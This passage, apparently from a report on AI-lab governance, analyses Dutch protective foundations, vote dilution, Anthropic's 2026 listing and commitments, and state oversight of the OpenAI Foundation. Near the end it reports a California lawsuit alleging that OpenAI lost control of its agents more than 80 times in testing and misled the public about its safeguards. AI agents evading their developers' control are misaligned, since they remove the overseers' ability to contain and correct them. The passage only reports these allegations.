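If the nominal value is €0.10, the new shares have a total nominal value of €100 and the foundation pays €25. If the ordinary shares cost €50 each, the bidder has spent €30,000.

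Even a bidder that bought all the ordinary shares could only tie with the foundation. The foundation often has a majority at a meeting, because some ordinary shareholders don't vote. If the bidder casts its 600 votes and the other shareholders cast only 100 of theirs, the foundation has 1,000 of 1,700 votes, or 59%.

Afterwards, the company cancels the preference shares and repays the foundation, and the other shareholders regain their old percentages. Foundations rarely need to exercise their options, because having one is enough to deter most bidders. Chazen and Werdmuller knew of only four that had done so in the previous 15 years, at the engineering group Stork, the chip-equipment maker ASM International, KPN and Mylan.

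### KPN and América Móvil

América Móvil, the Mexican telecoms group controlled by Carlos Slim, owned just under 30% of the Dutch telecoms company KPN in the summer of 2013. On 9 August it announced that it intended to bid for the rest. It planned to pay €2.40 a share, or about €7.2 billion in total, according to *América Móvil’s KPN deal threatened by KPN foundation* (Hibberd, 2013).

KPN's foundation voiced concern four days later and exercised its option on 29 August (Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, *Press releases*, 2013). It received 4,258,098,272 preference shares, which gave it half the votes minus one and reduced América Móvil's share of the votes to just under 15% (Telecompaper, *KPN foundation blocks America Movil bid*, 2013).

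KPN said at the time that the foundation objected to América Móvil announcing its bid without consulting the company. Chazen and Werdmuller report that several commentators found this unconvincing, because Dutch law allows a bidder to go straight to the shareholders. América Móvil was also still in talks with KPN's boards, the unions and the Dutch government. Some observers thought the foundation wanted to help KPN's board negotiate a higher price and better terms.

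*Mexican telecoms invader comes up against Dutch fortress* (Blenkinsop, 2013) reported that the two companies were discussing price by late September. They failed to agree, and América Móvil dropped the bid in October. According to Connectivity Business, América Móvil said the foundation had made the takeover "impossible". The foundation then asked KPN to cancel its shares. Shareholders approved this on 10 January 2014, and the cancellation took effect after a two-month objection period. By then the foundation had held its votes for a little over six months.

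KPN's other shareholders never got to accept or reject América Móvil's offer of €2.40 a share. The foundation may have strengthened KPN's position in the talks, but no deal followed. América Móvil kept its stake of about 30%, Mobile World Live reported, so KPN still had the same large shareholder after the foundation no longer had its votes.

### Mylan and Teva

The drug maker Mylan, whose shares traded on Nasdaq, was a Pennsylvania corporation until early 2015, when a merger made it a Dutch company. On 3 April it granted an option to a new foundation, shortly before its Israeli rival Teva bid about $40 billion for it. Teva also bought 4.61% of Mylan's shares, a stake that Teva (2015) said would allow it to bring a case before the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist business court in Amsterdam.

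Mylan was meanwhile trying to buy the drug company Perrigo, partly to drive Teva away, and needed its own shareholders' approval. On 23 July, before the vote, the foundation exercised its option to buy 488,388,431 preferred shares in Mylan (Mylan, 2015). It had to pay a quarter of their nominal value of one cent each, which would be about €1.2 million, while Mylan was worth more than $20 billion.

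The foundation argued that a takeover by Teva would damage competition in generic drugs, according to Drug Store News' *Dutch foundation exercises full call option on Mylan shares* (2015). The foundation said it would use its votes on the Perrigo deal only "to create a level playing field", according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mylan Uses Dutch Foundation to Thwart Teva’s Takeover Bid*. Observers expected it to cast just enough votes to cancel out Teva's. Teva called the foundation's decision "unwarranted" and said it might deprive Mylan's shareholders of the value of a merger.

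Teva withdrew four days later and announced a deal to buy Allergan's generics business. A deal of that size takes longer than four days to negotiate, so Teva was probably preparing to drop its bid before the foundation acted. Mylan's shareholders approved the Perrigo purchase, but most of Perrigo's shareholders refused to sell, so Mylan's shareholders got neither deal. Like KPN's shareholders, they never had the chance to accept the bid for their company.

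In October 2015, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission responded by requiring companies that move abroad through this kind of merger to hold a separate shareholder vote on each important governance change. According to press reports that Chazen and Werdmuller cite, the commission thought Mylan's shareholders had not received enough information about what becoming a Dutch company would mean.

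### What the courts allow

The Dutch Supreme Court set the main test in 2003, in a dispute between the property company Rodamco North America (RNA) and its shareholder Westfield. Under the current rule, according to *Corporate M and A 2026* (de Boorder, Garcia Nelen and colleagues, 2026), a defence must be necessary to protect the company, its business and its stakeholders, an adequate and proportionate response to the threat, and temporary. Courts do not accept indefinite use (Loyens & Loeff, *Introducing the Dutch protective foundation*). The foundation can give a board time to negotiate or find a better offer, but it is not supposed to keep a bidder out permanently.

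Buren's *Dutch Cabinet proposal for ‘legal time out’ in case of hostile takeovers* (2018) stresses that preference shares have no maximum duration. However, anyone who acquires 30% of the votes in a Dutch listed company must normally bid for all its shares, and a protective foundation is exempt for only two years. A foundation that held half the votes for longer would presumably have to make a bid, which it could not afford with a small bank loan.

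It is less certain who can enforce these limits. At Stork in 2007, two activist shareholders wanted to replace the supervisory board and break up the company, and the foundation exercised its option on preference shares. The Enterprise Chamber ordered Stork to cancel the shares because the option agreement covered only hostile bidders and corporate raiders. But it stopped the activists from removing the board during talks and appointed three neutral directors to mediate. The two sides eventually settled.

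In the ASM International case, the Enterprise Chamber wanted to investigate the foundation's conduct as well as the company's, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the Chamber could not review the foundation's decision in those proceedings. The Supreme Court also held that a board sets strategy and need not discuss it with shareholders first. Legal commentators criticised the ruling on the foundation, and Chazen and Werdmuller think a future challenger might avoid that ruling by attacking the foundation's option as part of the company's whole defence. When they wrote in 2015, no court had decided whether a foundation could block a bid that most ordinary shareholders supported.

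Since 2021, Dutch boards have also had a statutory response period of up to 250 days. The management board can invoke it, with the supervisory board's approval, when a hostile bidder appears or an activist tries to change the directors. During this period, shareholders cannot appoint, suspend or dismiss directors. They can still sell their shares to the bidder, but the bidder cannot quickly replace the board. Buren called the plan unnecessary because preference shares already gave companies time. However, directors can start the response period themselves, while the preference share defence depends on the foundation exercising its option.

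### Which companies have one

Protective foundations are common in the Netherlands, though estimates vary. Loyens & Loeff estimates that at least 35% of listed companies have one, while Buren wrote in 2018 that more than half could issue protective preference shares. In November 2026 the investors' association VEB published a study of the 75 largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange. According to Drimble's *Zo weren beursbedrijven ongewenste kopers en kritische aandeelhouders* (2026), the study found that bidders and critical shareholders often meet strong defences.

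The best-known company with such a foundation is ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. A 2006 entry in the Dutch financial regulator's register, AFM's *Stichting Preferente Aandelen ASML*, lists the foundation's option over about 486 million shares. ASML's authorised capital still includes preference shares. The construction group BAM has had a foundation since 1978 to protect its independence, continuity and identity, according to BAM's *Anti-takeover measures*.

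At Van Lanschot Kempen's foundation, the three board members responsible for these decisions in 2024 were a former partner at a law firm, a former chairman of an entertainment company, and a former chief executive of a car distributor and a bank. They are well qualified to judge a takeover bid, but probably not to judge the dangers of an AI model.

### Independence is not a safety mission

A protective foundation defends a company's independence, and usually its sitting directors too. It can't appoint directors whenever it likes, as OpenAI's Foundation can, or block a specific decision, as the holder of a golden share can. If an AI lab's own board wanted to release a dangerous model, the foundation would have no bidder or activist to justify using its option to buy preference shares.

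A lab could write a broader purpose into the option agreement, so that abandoning the safety mission counted as a threat. The foundation would then have half the votes, but only for a limited time, whereas the lab would need supervision for as long as it built powerful models. Chazen and Werdmuller point out that the defence works only if the foundation's board shares the concerns of the company's board. If a lab's managers grew careless about safety, a foundation that shared the company board's concerns would protect those managers.

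De Boorder and colleagues describe a less common Dutch arrangement that comes closer to permanent control. A foundation holds all the company's shares from the day of listing, and investors buy depositary receipts, which pass on the dividends but carry no votes. The foundation normally authorises investors to vote but can withhold permission when a bidder or activist threatens the company, so this too is a defence against outsiders.

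OpenAI would gain little from a protective foundation, because investors already cannot end its Foundation's control without consent. Anthropic might gain more after its founders leave, when their 50.1% of the general vote would lapse and a large investor could try to gather support for overriding the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Suppose an override needed 75% of the votes and holders of 80% supported it. If a protective foundation took up new shares with as many votes as all the existing shares and opposed the change, support would fall to 40%. Investors could fairly object that Anthropic had promised them a way to correct the trust and then made it unusable.

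### Would Delaware allow it?

Delaware law, which governs both AI labs, allows something similar. A company's charter can authorise voting preferred stock, and the company can grant options on it. Delaware has no exact equivalent of the Dutch foundation, but a purpose trust could hold the option.

If someone acquires too large a stake, the usual American poison pill lets every other shareholder buy stock cheaply, so the acquirer's holding loses economic value as well as voting power. The Dutch version instead gives one friendly body votes with almost no economic value.

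Delaware courts require a takeover defence to be reasonable and proportionate to the threat, under a test from the 1985 case *Unocal*. Chazen and Werdmuller compare this test to the Dutch rule. Delaware judges are also suspicious of directors who issue voting shares mainly to win an election or to stop shareholders from holding a meaningful one. An option that investors knew about when they bought their shares would therefore probably be safer than one granted during a takeover fight.

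A lab listed on Nasdaq might also need shareholder approval to issue shares to a protective foundation. Nasdaq generally requires approval for certain share issues of 20% or more, and the foundation would receive far more votes than that. Nasdaq declined to say whether the rule applied to Mylan's preference shares. A lab that wanted this defence would do best to get its shareholders' approval in advance. At Anthropic, the founders could approve it with their own votes if a simple majority of the general vote were enough.

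## Does control survive the need for capital?

A controlling body can keep its votes however much money the company raises, provided the charter separates those votes from the number of shares, but the freedom to use them is harder to keep. Anthropic came to the stock market with about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, which the company would still have to pay if its directors held back a profitable model.

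### How new shares dilute votes

Suppose a foundation has 25% of a company's capital in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares. By the usual formula, the foundation has 76.9% of the votes. The company then sells new one-vote shares equal to a fraction *n* of its original capital, and the foundation buys none. Its share of the votes becomes:

2.5 / (3.25 + *n*)

When the new shares equal half the original capital, the foundation has 66.7% of the votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority. It loses its simple majority when the new shares reach 175% of the original capital, at which point it owns 9.1% of the company. More generally, a holder with a fraction *a* of the original capital in ten-vote shares loses its majority once new shares reach 11*a* − 1 times the original capital.

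| New shares as a share of original capital | Foundation with 51% of the capital, one vote a share | Foundation with 25% of the capital, ten votes a share | Holder of a fixed 50.1% | Holder of a right to appoint most directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% of votes | 76.9% | 50.1% | Appoints most directors |
| 50% | 34.0% | 66.7% | 50.1% | No change |
| 100% | 25.5% | 58.8% | 50.1% | No change |
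| 175% | 18.5% | 50.0% | 50.1% | No change |
| 300% | 12.8% | 40.0% | 50.1% | No change |

The foundation with one vote per share loses its majority when the company issues new shares equal to just 2% of its capital.

Ten-vote shares would not have kept Anthropic's founders in control for long. Before the listing, Weinberg and Pau, reporters at The Information, wrote that the founders had small stakes compared with other technology founders and had never had extra votes. If they had held a tenth of the company in ten-vote shares while every other share had one vote, they would have started with 52.6% of the votes. Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the listing and the accompanying private placement, on top of roughly 12 billion existing shares, which would have reduced the founders' share of the votes to about 49.5%.

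The Class F share avoids this because its 50.1% is fixed. New shares also don't affect the power of the trust or the OpenAI Foundation to choose directors.

When votes cannot be diluted, outside investors lose a check on how much capital founders raise. Founders with ten-vote shares gradually give up control as they keep raising capital, so they have a reason to raise only what they need. Anthropic's founders can sell new shares indefinitely without losing control in this way.

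### Carlsberg's 2007 charter change

The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital, a much stricter condition than a majority of the votes. Whenever Carlsberg sold new shares, the foundation had to buy about half of them or already hold a stake large enough to absorb the dilution, which made large share issues very expensive for it. In 2007 the foundation changed the minimum to 25% of the capital and 51% of the votes.

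Carlsberg used its new room to issue shares within a year. In January 2008 it agreed with Heineken to buy the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle for about £7.8 billion and divide the business. Carlsberg's part included the French brewer Kronenbourg and the half it did not already own of Baltic Beverages Holding, the largest brewer in Russia. To help pay for this, Carlsberg sold about 76 million new B shares in June 2008 at DKK 400 each, which raised roughly DKK 30.5 billion and doubled the number of shares.

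Under the old charter, the foundation would have needed about DKK 15.6 billion to keep 51% of the capital. Instead, it let its stake fall from just over half to about 30%. It still had around three-quarters of the votes because it owned nearly all of the A shares, which had ten votes each and carried 74% of the votes even after the share issue.

The foundation therefore gave up much of its claim on profits to let the company grow, but kept all of its control. It could do this because it started with far more capital than it needed to keep control. Carlsberg also needed the money for a single purchase. The share issue was worth a little over $6 billion at the time, and Anthropic raised nearly twenty times as much in November 2026.

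### What Anthropic raised and what it owes

On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The underwriters then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the selling stockholders received the rest.

At the same time, seven chip and cloud computing companies bought 313 million Class N shares at the same price, for $26.0 billion. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Class N has no general vote, so issuing these shares did not dilute even the Class A holders' votes.

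Anthropic's commitments are larger still, totaling $895.4 billion in the amended filing of 2 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cites this figure and adds that the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that set no fixed amount. The Tech Portal reports how much is due within twelve months and how much cash the company had at the end of September.

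| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | 131.8 |
| Anthropic's proceeds from the public offering, before fees | 91.6 |
| Private placement | 26.0 |
| **Money available** | **249.4** |
| **Purchases and leases committed** | **895.4** |
| Part of these due within twelve months | 69.8 |

The available money is slightly overstated, because Google's part of the placement includes money it had already promised to invest (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). Even so, the listing and the existing cash together cover only about 28% of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

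Customers may provide much of the capital Anthropic needs. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. However, the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It can roughly cover its current costs from sales, but it has signed contracts sized for a much larger business.

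According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic has promised at least $417 billion for chips and servers since late 2025, and owes that amount regardless of how its business is doing. That is about five years of revenue at the October rate. Some of the contracts, however, allow cancellation.

### Did investors pay less for weak votes?

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or elect the trust's directors, so in theory they should have paid less for their shares. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could make a takeover more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warns that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, reducing near-term shareholder value. Hershey's shares rose by a quarter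 on news that its trust might sell, so the chance of a takeover can be worth a good deal. It is probably worth less at Anthropic, since few buyers could afford a company valued at more than $1 trillion.

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, investors ordered about six times the number of shares on offer. The $83 price was above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had set eight days earlier, and 41% above what private investors had paid in May.

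None of this rules out a discount. If weak votes lowered the price by 5%, the same company with ordinary votes would have sold its shares at about $87.40, and Anthropic would have received another $4.8 billion. An outsider could not detect a gap of $4.40 a share when the final price was $9 above the middle of the range. Expectations had also moved by much more than that since August, when investors talked of a $2 trillion valuation. Hürriyet reported that slower growth in the third quarter had cut this to around $1.3 trillion. The offer price implied about $1.5 trillion on the same broad share count, which includes employees' options.

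Researchers often measure the value of a vote by comparing two publicly traded classes of one company's shares, but only Anthropic's Class A trades. The private placement doesn't show that the Class A vote was worthless, even though its buyers paid $83 for nonvoting Class N shares and the public paid the same for Class A. The contracts set the placement price equal to the offering price. Class N shares also generally gain a vote when their holders sell them to outsiders, and the seven buyers had business reasons to invest in a customer.

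A better estimate would need many listings with different voting terms, or an event that changed the votes at Anthropic without changing its business. The end of the Class F share would be such an event, if enough founders leave.

### How investors changed OpenAI

OpenAI's investors used its need for money to change the terms of their investment. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. According to press reports at the time, the money would remain debt unless OpenAI restructured within two years and removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI was then losing billions of dollars a year and would have struggled to repay it.

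SoftBank attached a similar condition to a much larger round, worth up to $40 billion, in March 2025. SoftBank could reduce the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring two months before the deadline.

These investors could not appoint or remove the nonprofit's directors, but they had enough leverage because they could withhold money the directors thought the mission required. The nonprofit kept its power over the board but gave up the cap.

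SoftBank and the others invested even though the Foundation still appointed every director. They seem to have cared more about the cap on profits than about votes. Anthropic's buyers also accepted weak voting rights, and nothing caps their profits. So a lab may find it fairly easy to sell shares that carry little say and much harder to sell shares with a limited return. Both companies raised money during an investment boom, though, and investors might demand more say in a worse market.

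OpenAI has since put off its own listing. Sam Altman said the company did so to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. If that was the main reason, it is an example of a lab delaying access to capital for the sake of safety. But the market had also become less favorable. The Business Times reported that chipmakers and cloud companies had come under pressure in the weeks before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI could also still raise money privately, so it could wait more easily than a company that was running out of cash.

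### Suppliers who are also shareholders

After the listing, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, which cites TechCrunch. Amazon also kept notes that could raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares give them no say over directors. But Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. Both companies also sell Claude to their own customers.

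Amazon's interests as a supplier differ from those of an ordinary shareholder. If Anthropic spends an unnecessary dollar on Amazon's servers, Amazon bears about 15 cents of the cost through its stake and takes in a dollar of sales. It gains whenever its profit margin on that dollar is above 15%. Amazon therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to use more computing power than would be best for Anthropic's other shareholders, and a pause in training or deployment would reduce that use.

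A supplier has the most leverage when the lab wants something new. Long contracts bind both sides, so Google cannot withdraw capacity just because it dislikes a decision by Anthropic's board. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has contracted for, and suppliers decide who gets scarce chips and on what terms. EconoTimes reported that cloud marketplaces also brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

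Anthropic has reduced this dependence by spreading its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it can move work between them as prices and performance change. The share of its revenue from cloud marketplaces was also slightly lower than a year earlier. A supplier wouldn't necessarily press for a risky release either, because a model that helped criminals break into cloud systems would hurt Amazon, Google and Microsoft more than most companies.

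Anthropic also depends on its suppliers' lenders. It warns in its prospectus that some computing providers rely on outside finance to buy chips and build capacity. If they lost that finance, they might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver. Neither the trust nor the founders could use their votes to do anything about this.

### Lenders

Lenders usually protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in a loan contract. A borrower may have to keep a minimum amount of cash or limit further borrowing. If it breaks a covenant, the lenders can demand early repayment or ask for concessions in return for a waiver. A board that wants to give up revenue for safety may therefore have to check whether the company would still meet its covenants.

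This pressure looks small at Anthropic for now. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* puts Anthropic's debt at $6.2 billion, which the company calls "substantial" but could repay twenty times over from its cash. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so borrowing on the scale of its computing contracts would be expensive and would probably come with stricter covenants.

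Even a fixed share of the votes can be lost in bankruptcy. Creditors rank ahead of shareholders, and an American court can approve a reorganisation that cancels every existing share and gives the company to its creditors. The lack of economic rights would not by itself protect the Class T and Class F shares, and OpenAI's Class N share could be cancelled in the same way. Heavy fixed commitments are therefore a distant threat to the controlling bodies' formal powers, but they could restrict those bodies' freedom to act much sooner.

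### Staff and controllers with money in the company

Anthropic's employees would lose a lot of money if the share price fell. Freedom Bunker counts 1.77 billion employee options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.07 billion unvested share awards. At $83 a share, these were worth about $230 billion, or around $43 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Former employees presumably hold some of the options, and senior staff presumably hold far more than others. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce that average by more than $4 million.

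According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. The co-founders and other large holders may have to wait a year. A dispute over a dangerous model during that time would put at risk the value of shares that holders can't yet sell.

This matters for the trust because employees can vote on the designated board seat and because they could leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Class E votes depend mainly on the shares that employees have pledged to charity, which weakens the link between votes and personal wealth. An employee who has pledged most of her shares loses little herself when the price falls. But the causes she supports would still lose money, and she may care about them as much as about her own savings.

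The founders are in a similar position on a larger scale. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for around $280 million and kept a holding worth close to $20 billion. They have enough votes to resist any outside shareholder who wants a faster release, but they would also profit from one.

Anthropic's trust has no economic stake in the company, so it would lose nothing if the company's value fell. The OpenAI Foundation has a stake in OpenAI that was worth $130 billion at closing. If its safety committee halted a release and OpenAI's value fell by 20%, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion, slightly more than the $25 billion it has committed to its charitable programmes.

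The Foundation could reduce this conflict by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. The sales would not weaken its control, and a listing would make them easier.

### What a delay would cost

If the trust's directors held back a new Claude model for six months because they thought it was too dangerous, Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue. According to Hürriyet, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so customers evidently move quickly to newer ones. If revenue fell to half its third-quarter level for those six months, Anthropic would lose about $17 billion in sales. It would also have to pay roughly $35 billion for computing in that time, if the next year's commitments fall due evenly.

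Anthropic has about $249 billion, so it could afford this. The listing has given the trust's directors more freedom in this respect, because they would not have to ask investors for money during the dispute. OpenAI's directors had no such reserve in 2024.

A pause of several years would be harder to afford. Business Today reports that more than $450 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by 2030. If growth stopped, the company would have to renegotiate its contracts or sell shares to investors who knew why it needed the money. The trust could still elect its four directors throughout, but they might not have the money to continue the pause.

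Competition makes the directors' choice harder even when the company has plenty of cash. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals with weaker ones. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down on its own, and that it would want the rest of the industry to slow down with it.

A lab could protect some of its freedom by negotiating supplier contracts that let it defer payments or resell unused capacity when its board halts a model on safety grounds. Suppliers would charge for that option, and a lab would get better terms by asking before it signs than during a pause.

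## What can attorneys general and tax authorities require of the controlling bodies?

State attorneys general can demand information from the OpenAI Foundation and sue its directors if they neglect its mission. Attorneys general have no comparable power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because it isn't a charity. Federal tax law could make it very expensive for the Foundation to keep control of OpenAI, but only if the Foundation stopped being a public charity.

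### Why a charity answers to the state

A charity has no owners to vote out or sue careless directors, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to act, so American states leave enforcement to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's extreme case are "all of humanity". Delaware supervises the OpenAI Foundation because it is incorporated there, and California does because it operates and holds assets there.

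An attorney general's mildest power is to require information. Charities have to file regular reports, and the attorney general can subpoena other documents. Charities also generally have to give notice before they sell most of their assets, so the attorney general has time to object. An objection doesn't stop a deal by itself, but investors seldom want to complete one while a state is suing over it. That reluctance gave California and Delaware much of their leverage over OpenAI in 2025.

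Attorneys general must go to court to use their strongest powers, which include blocking a transaction, making directors repay money and removing directors. Denmark's foundation authority can replace a foundation's board without going to court first.

American courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the decision. An attorney general who thought the Foundation had let OpenAI release a dangerous model would therefore have to show more than poor judgement. The overlap between the two boards might help the state's case, since a court has less reason to defer to directors with divided loyalties.

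Expertise is another limit, since offices that mostly handle misspent donations probably employ few people who can judge an AI model. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis for its 2025 review. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, four months after California settled its terms with OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still building a programme to hold AI companies accountable.

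Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, so local interests can influence what they ask for, as happened when Pennsylvania's attorney general blocked the sale of Hershey. The 2025 memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta listed the protection of charitable assets and safety alongside OpenAI's promise to stay in the state, which has little to do with benefiting all of humanity.

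### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

Besides the rules on appointing directors and halting models, the California Attorney General obtained terms that let his office follow what OpenAI does:

| Subject | OpenAI's obligation |
|---|---|
| Meetings | Members of a Foundation board committee are available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter or more often |
| Information | Timely information about operations and progress towards the mission, and a copy of the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right |
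| Notice | 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California |
| Company board | A majority of independent directors, and only independent directors on the audit, pay and nominating committees |
| Public reporting | A report on progress towards the mission at least once a year |

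Delaware's statement of no objection contains most of the same commitments. Its notice rule leaves out only the move from California, according to Not For Private Gain.

The notice rule gives an attorney general who opposes a proposed sale three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or a court to stop it. Neither state can veto the sale under this rule. In California, the three weeks start only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense. But that clause covers only deals that require notice, so the Foundation would not have to pay under it for experts to examine a safety failure such as the attack on Hugging Face.

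The memorandum has no end date and can be ended only with the written consent of both sides, but some of its main protections could lapse while it is still in force. The Foundation keeps its sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors, and its right to approve a sale or a new mission, only while it holds OpenAI's Class N share, which its board may decide to give up. That would presumably count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice. The state could then argue in court that the Foundation's board was breaching its duty to the mission, but the memorandum itself would not prevent the board from giving up the share.

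The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Bonta also made his agreement conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him and reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he could try to challenge the restructuring itself. A court would probably prefer a milder remedy, especially once the public had bought shares.

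Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum. If the company breaks a term, the state's contractual claim is against the Foundation, which would have to use its control of the company to correct the problem. A deputy general counsel at one of the company's subsidiaries signed the memorandum for the Foundation, a small sign of how much the Foundation depended on the company it was promising to oversee.

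### Whether OpenAI has kept to the terms

In September 2026, the campaigners at Not For Private Gain checked twenty of OpenAI's commitments and rated five as met and eight as presumably met. They thought OpenAI might be in breach of three others: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough staff and resources, and having an independent majority on the company's board. The remaining four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. One of those four was the commitment to appoint a second Foundation-only director, which Christiano's appointment has since fulfilled.

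Outsiders can check little about the eight commitments that OpenAI has "presumably" met. They include regular meetings with the attorneys general, but nothing about the timing or content of those meetings is public. The annual report should help, but OpenAI had not published its first one when Not For Private Gain wrote.

*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. It accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". It also criticizes OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement, whereas *Not For Private Gain* rates the commitment to keep the mission as met. Both can be right, because the memorandum protects the mission as worded in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI could describe it differently elsewhere without a breach.

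In July 2026 the campaigners Bracy and Aguilar wrote that the attorney general's office, answering their public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They mentioned this straight after the conditions of the restructuring but did not say what the investigation was about, so their account is weak evidence that California suspected a breach of the memorandum.

In September, Bonta's office announced a formal cybersecurity inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and at the start of October it served OpenAI with a subpoena containing further questions, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

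On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

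OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

The complaint rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses. Bonta may have found these easier to use than charity law. To win a nuisance claim, he has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, whereas a charity case would probably depend on what the Foundation's directors knew and how they weighed it. Consumer law also provides for civil penalties, but the memorandum does not.

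Bonta also complains that OpenAI stonewalled his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and timely information. If his account is accurate, those promises did not get him the information he needed when something went wrong.

Suing the Foundation puts the attorney general in an awkward position, because any penalty it paid would come out of charitable assets that his office is supposed to protect. A penalty on the company would also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares, though the other shareholders would bear part of the loss.

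Other state cases against OpenAI concern consumer protection and are unrelated to the Foundation's control. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating how OpenAI treats its users, including children, and their data. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that New York had issued a subpoena for records on advertising, health data and minors. At least eight states have since sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

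### Elon Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

A private person can rarely sue to enforce a charity's purpose. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, refused to let Hershey's alumni do so. States restrict such suits partly to protect charities from being sued by every unhappy donor. California's attorney general can authorise a private person to sue in the state's name, but keeps control of the case.

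Musk, a co-founder and early donor, argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had donated to support. His suit also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In early 2025 Bonta asked to be dismissed, partly under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from private suits in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). A donor could not easily force the attorney general to join a lawsuit.

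The trial ended in May 2026 with a verdict against Musk. That decided his claims against OpenAI, but a trial verdict sets no precedent for other donors. The verdict also did not affect the attorneys general's own powers over the Foundation, which they had reserved.

The case still revealed information that state supervision had not made public, including Kolter's evidence about delayed models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain points out that his description omits the oversight the Foundation promised the two states it would provide.

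### Could OpenAI change the terms before it lists?

The memorandum does not forbid changes, and OpenAI can ask for them at any time. California would have to agree, and OpenAI would need to settle any matching change with Delaware separately.

OpenAI may be able to list its shares without changing how the Foundation controls it. The memorandum does not require the California attorney general's consent to a listing, and OpenAI could sell shares that leave the Foundation's power over directors intact. If investors insisted on more say over the board, the Foundation would have to approve the change and give the attorney general the required 21 days' notice.

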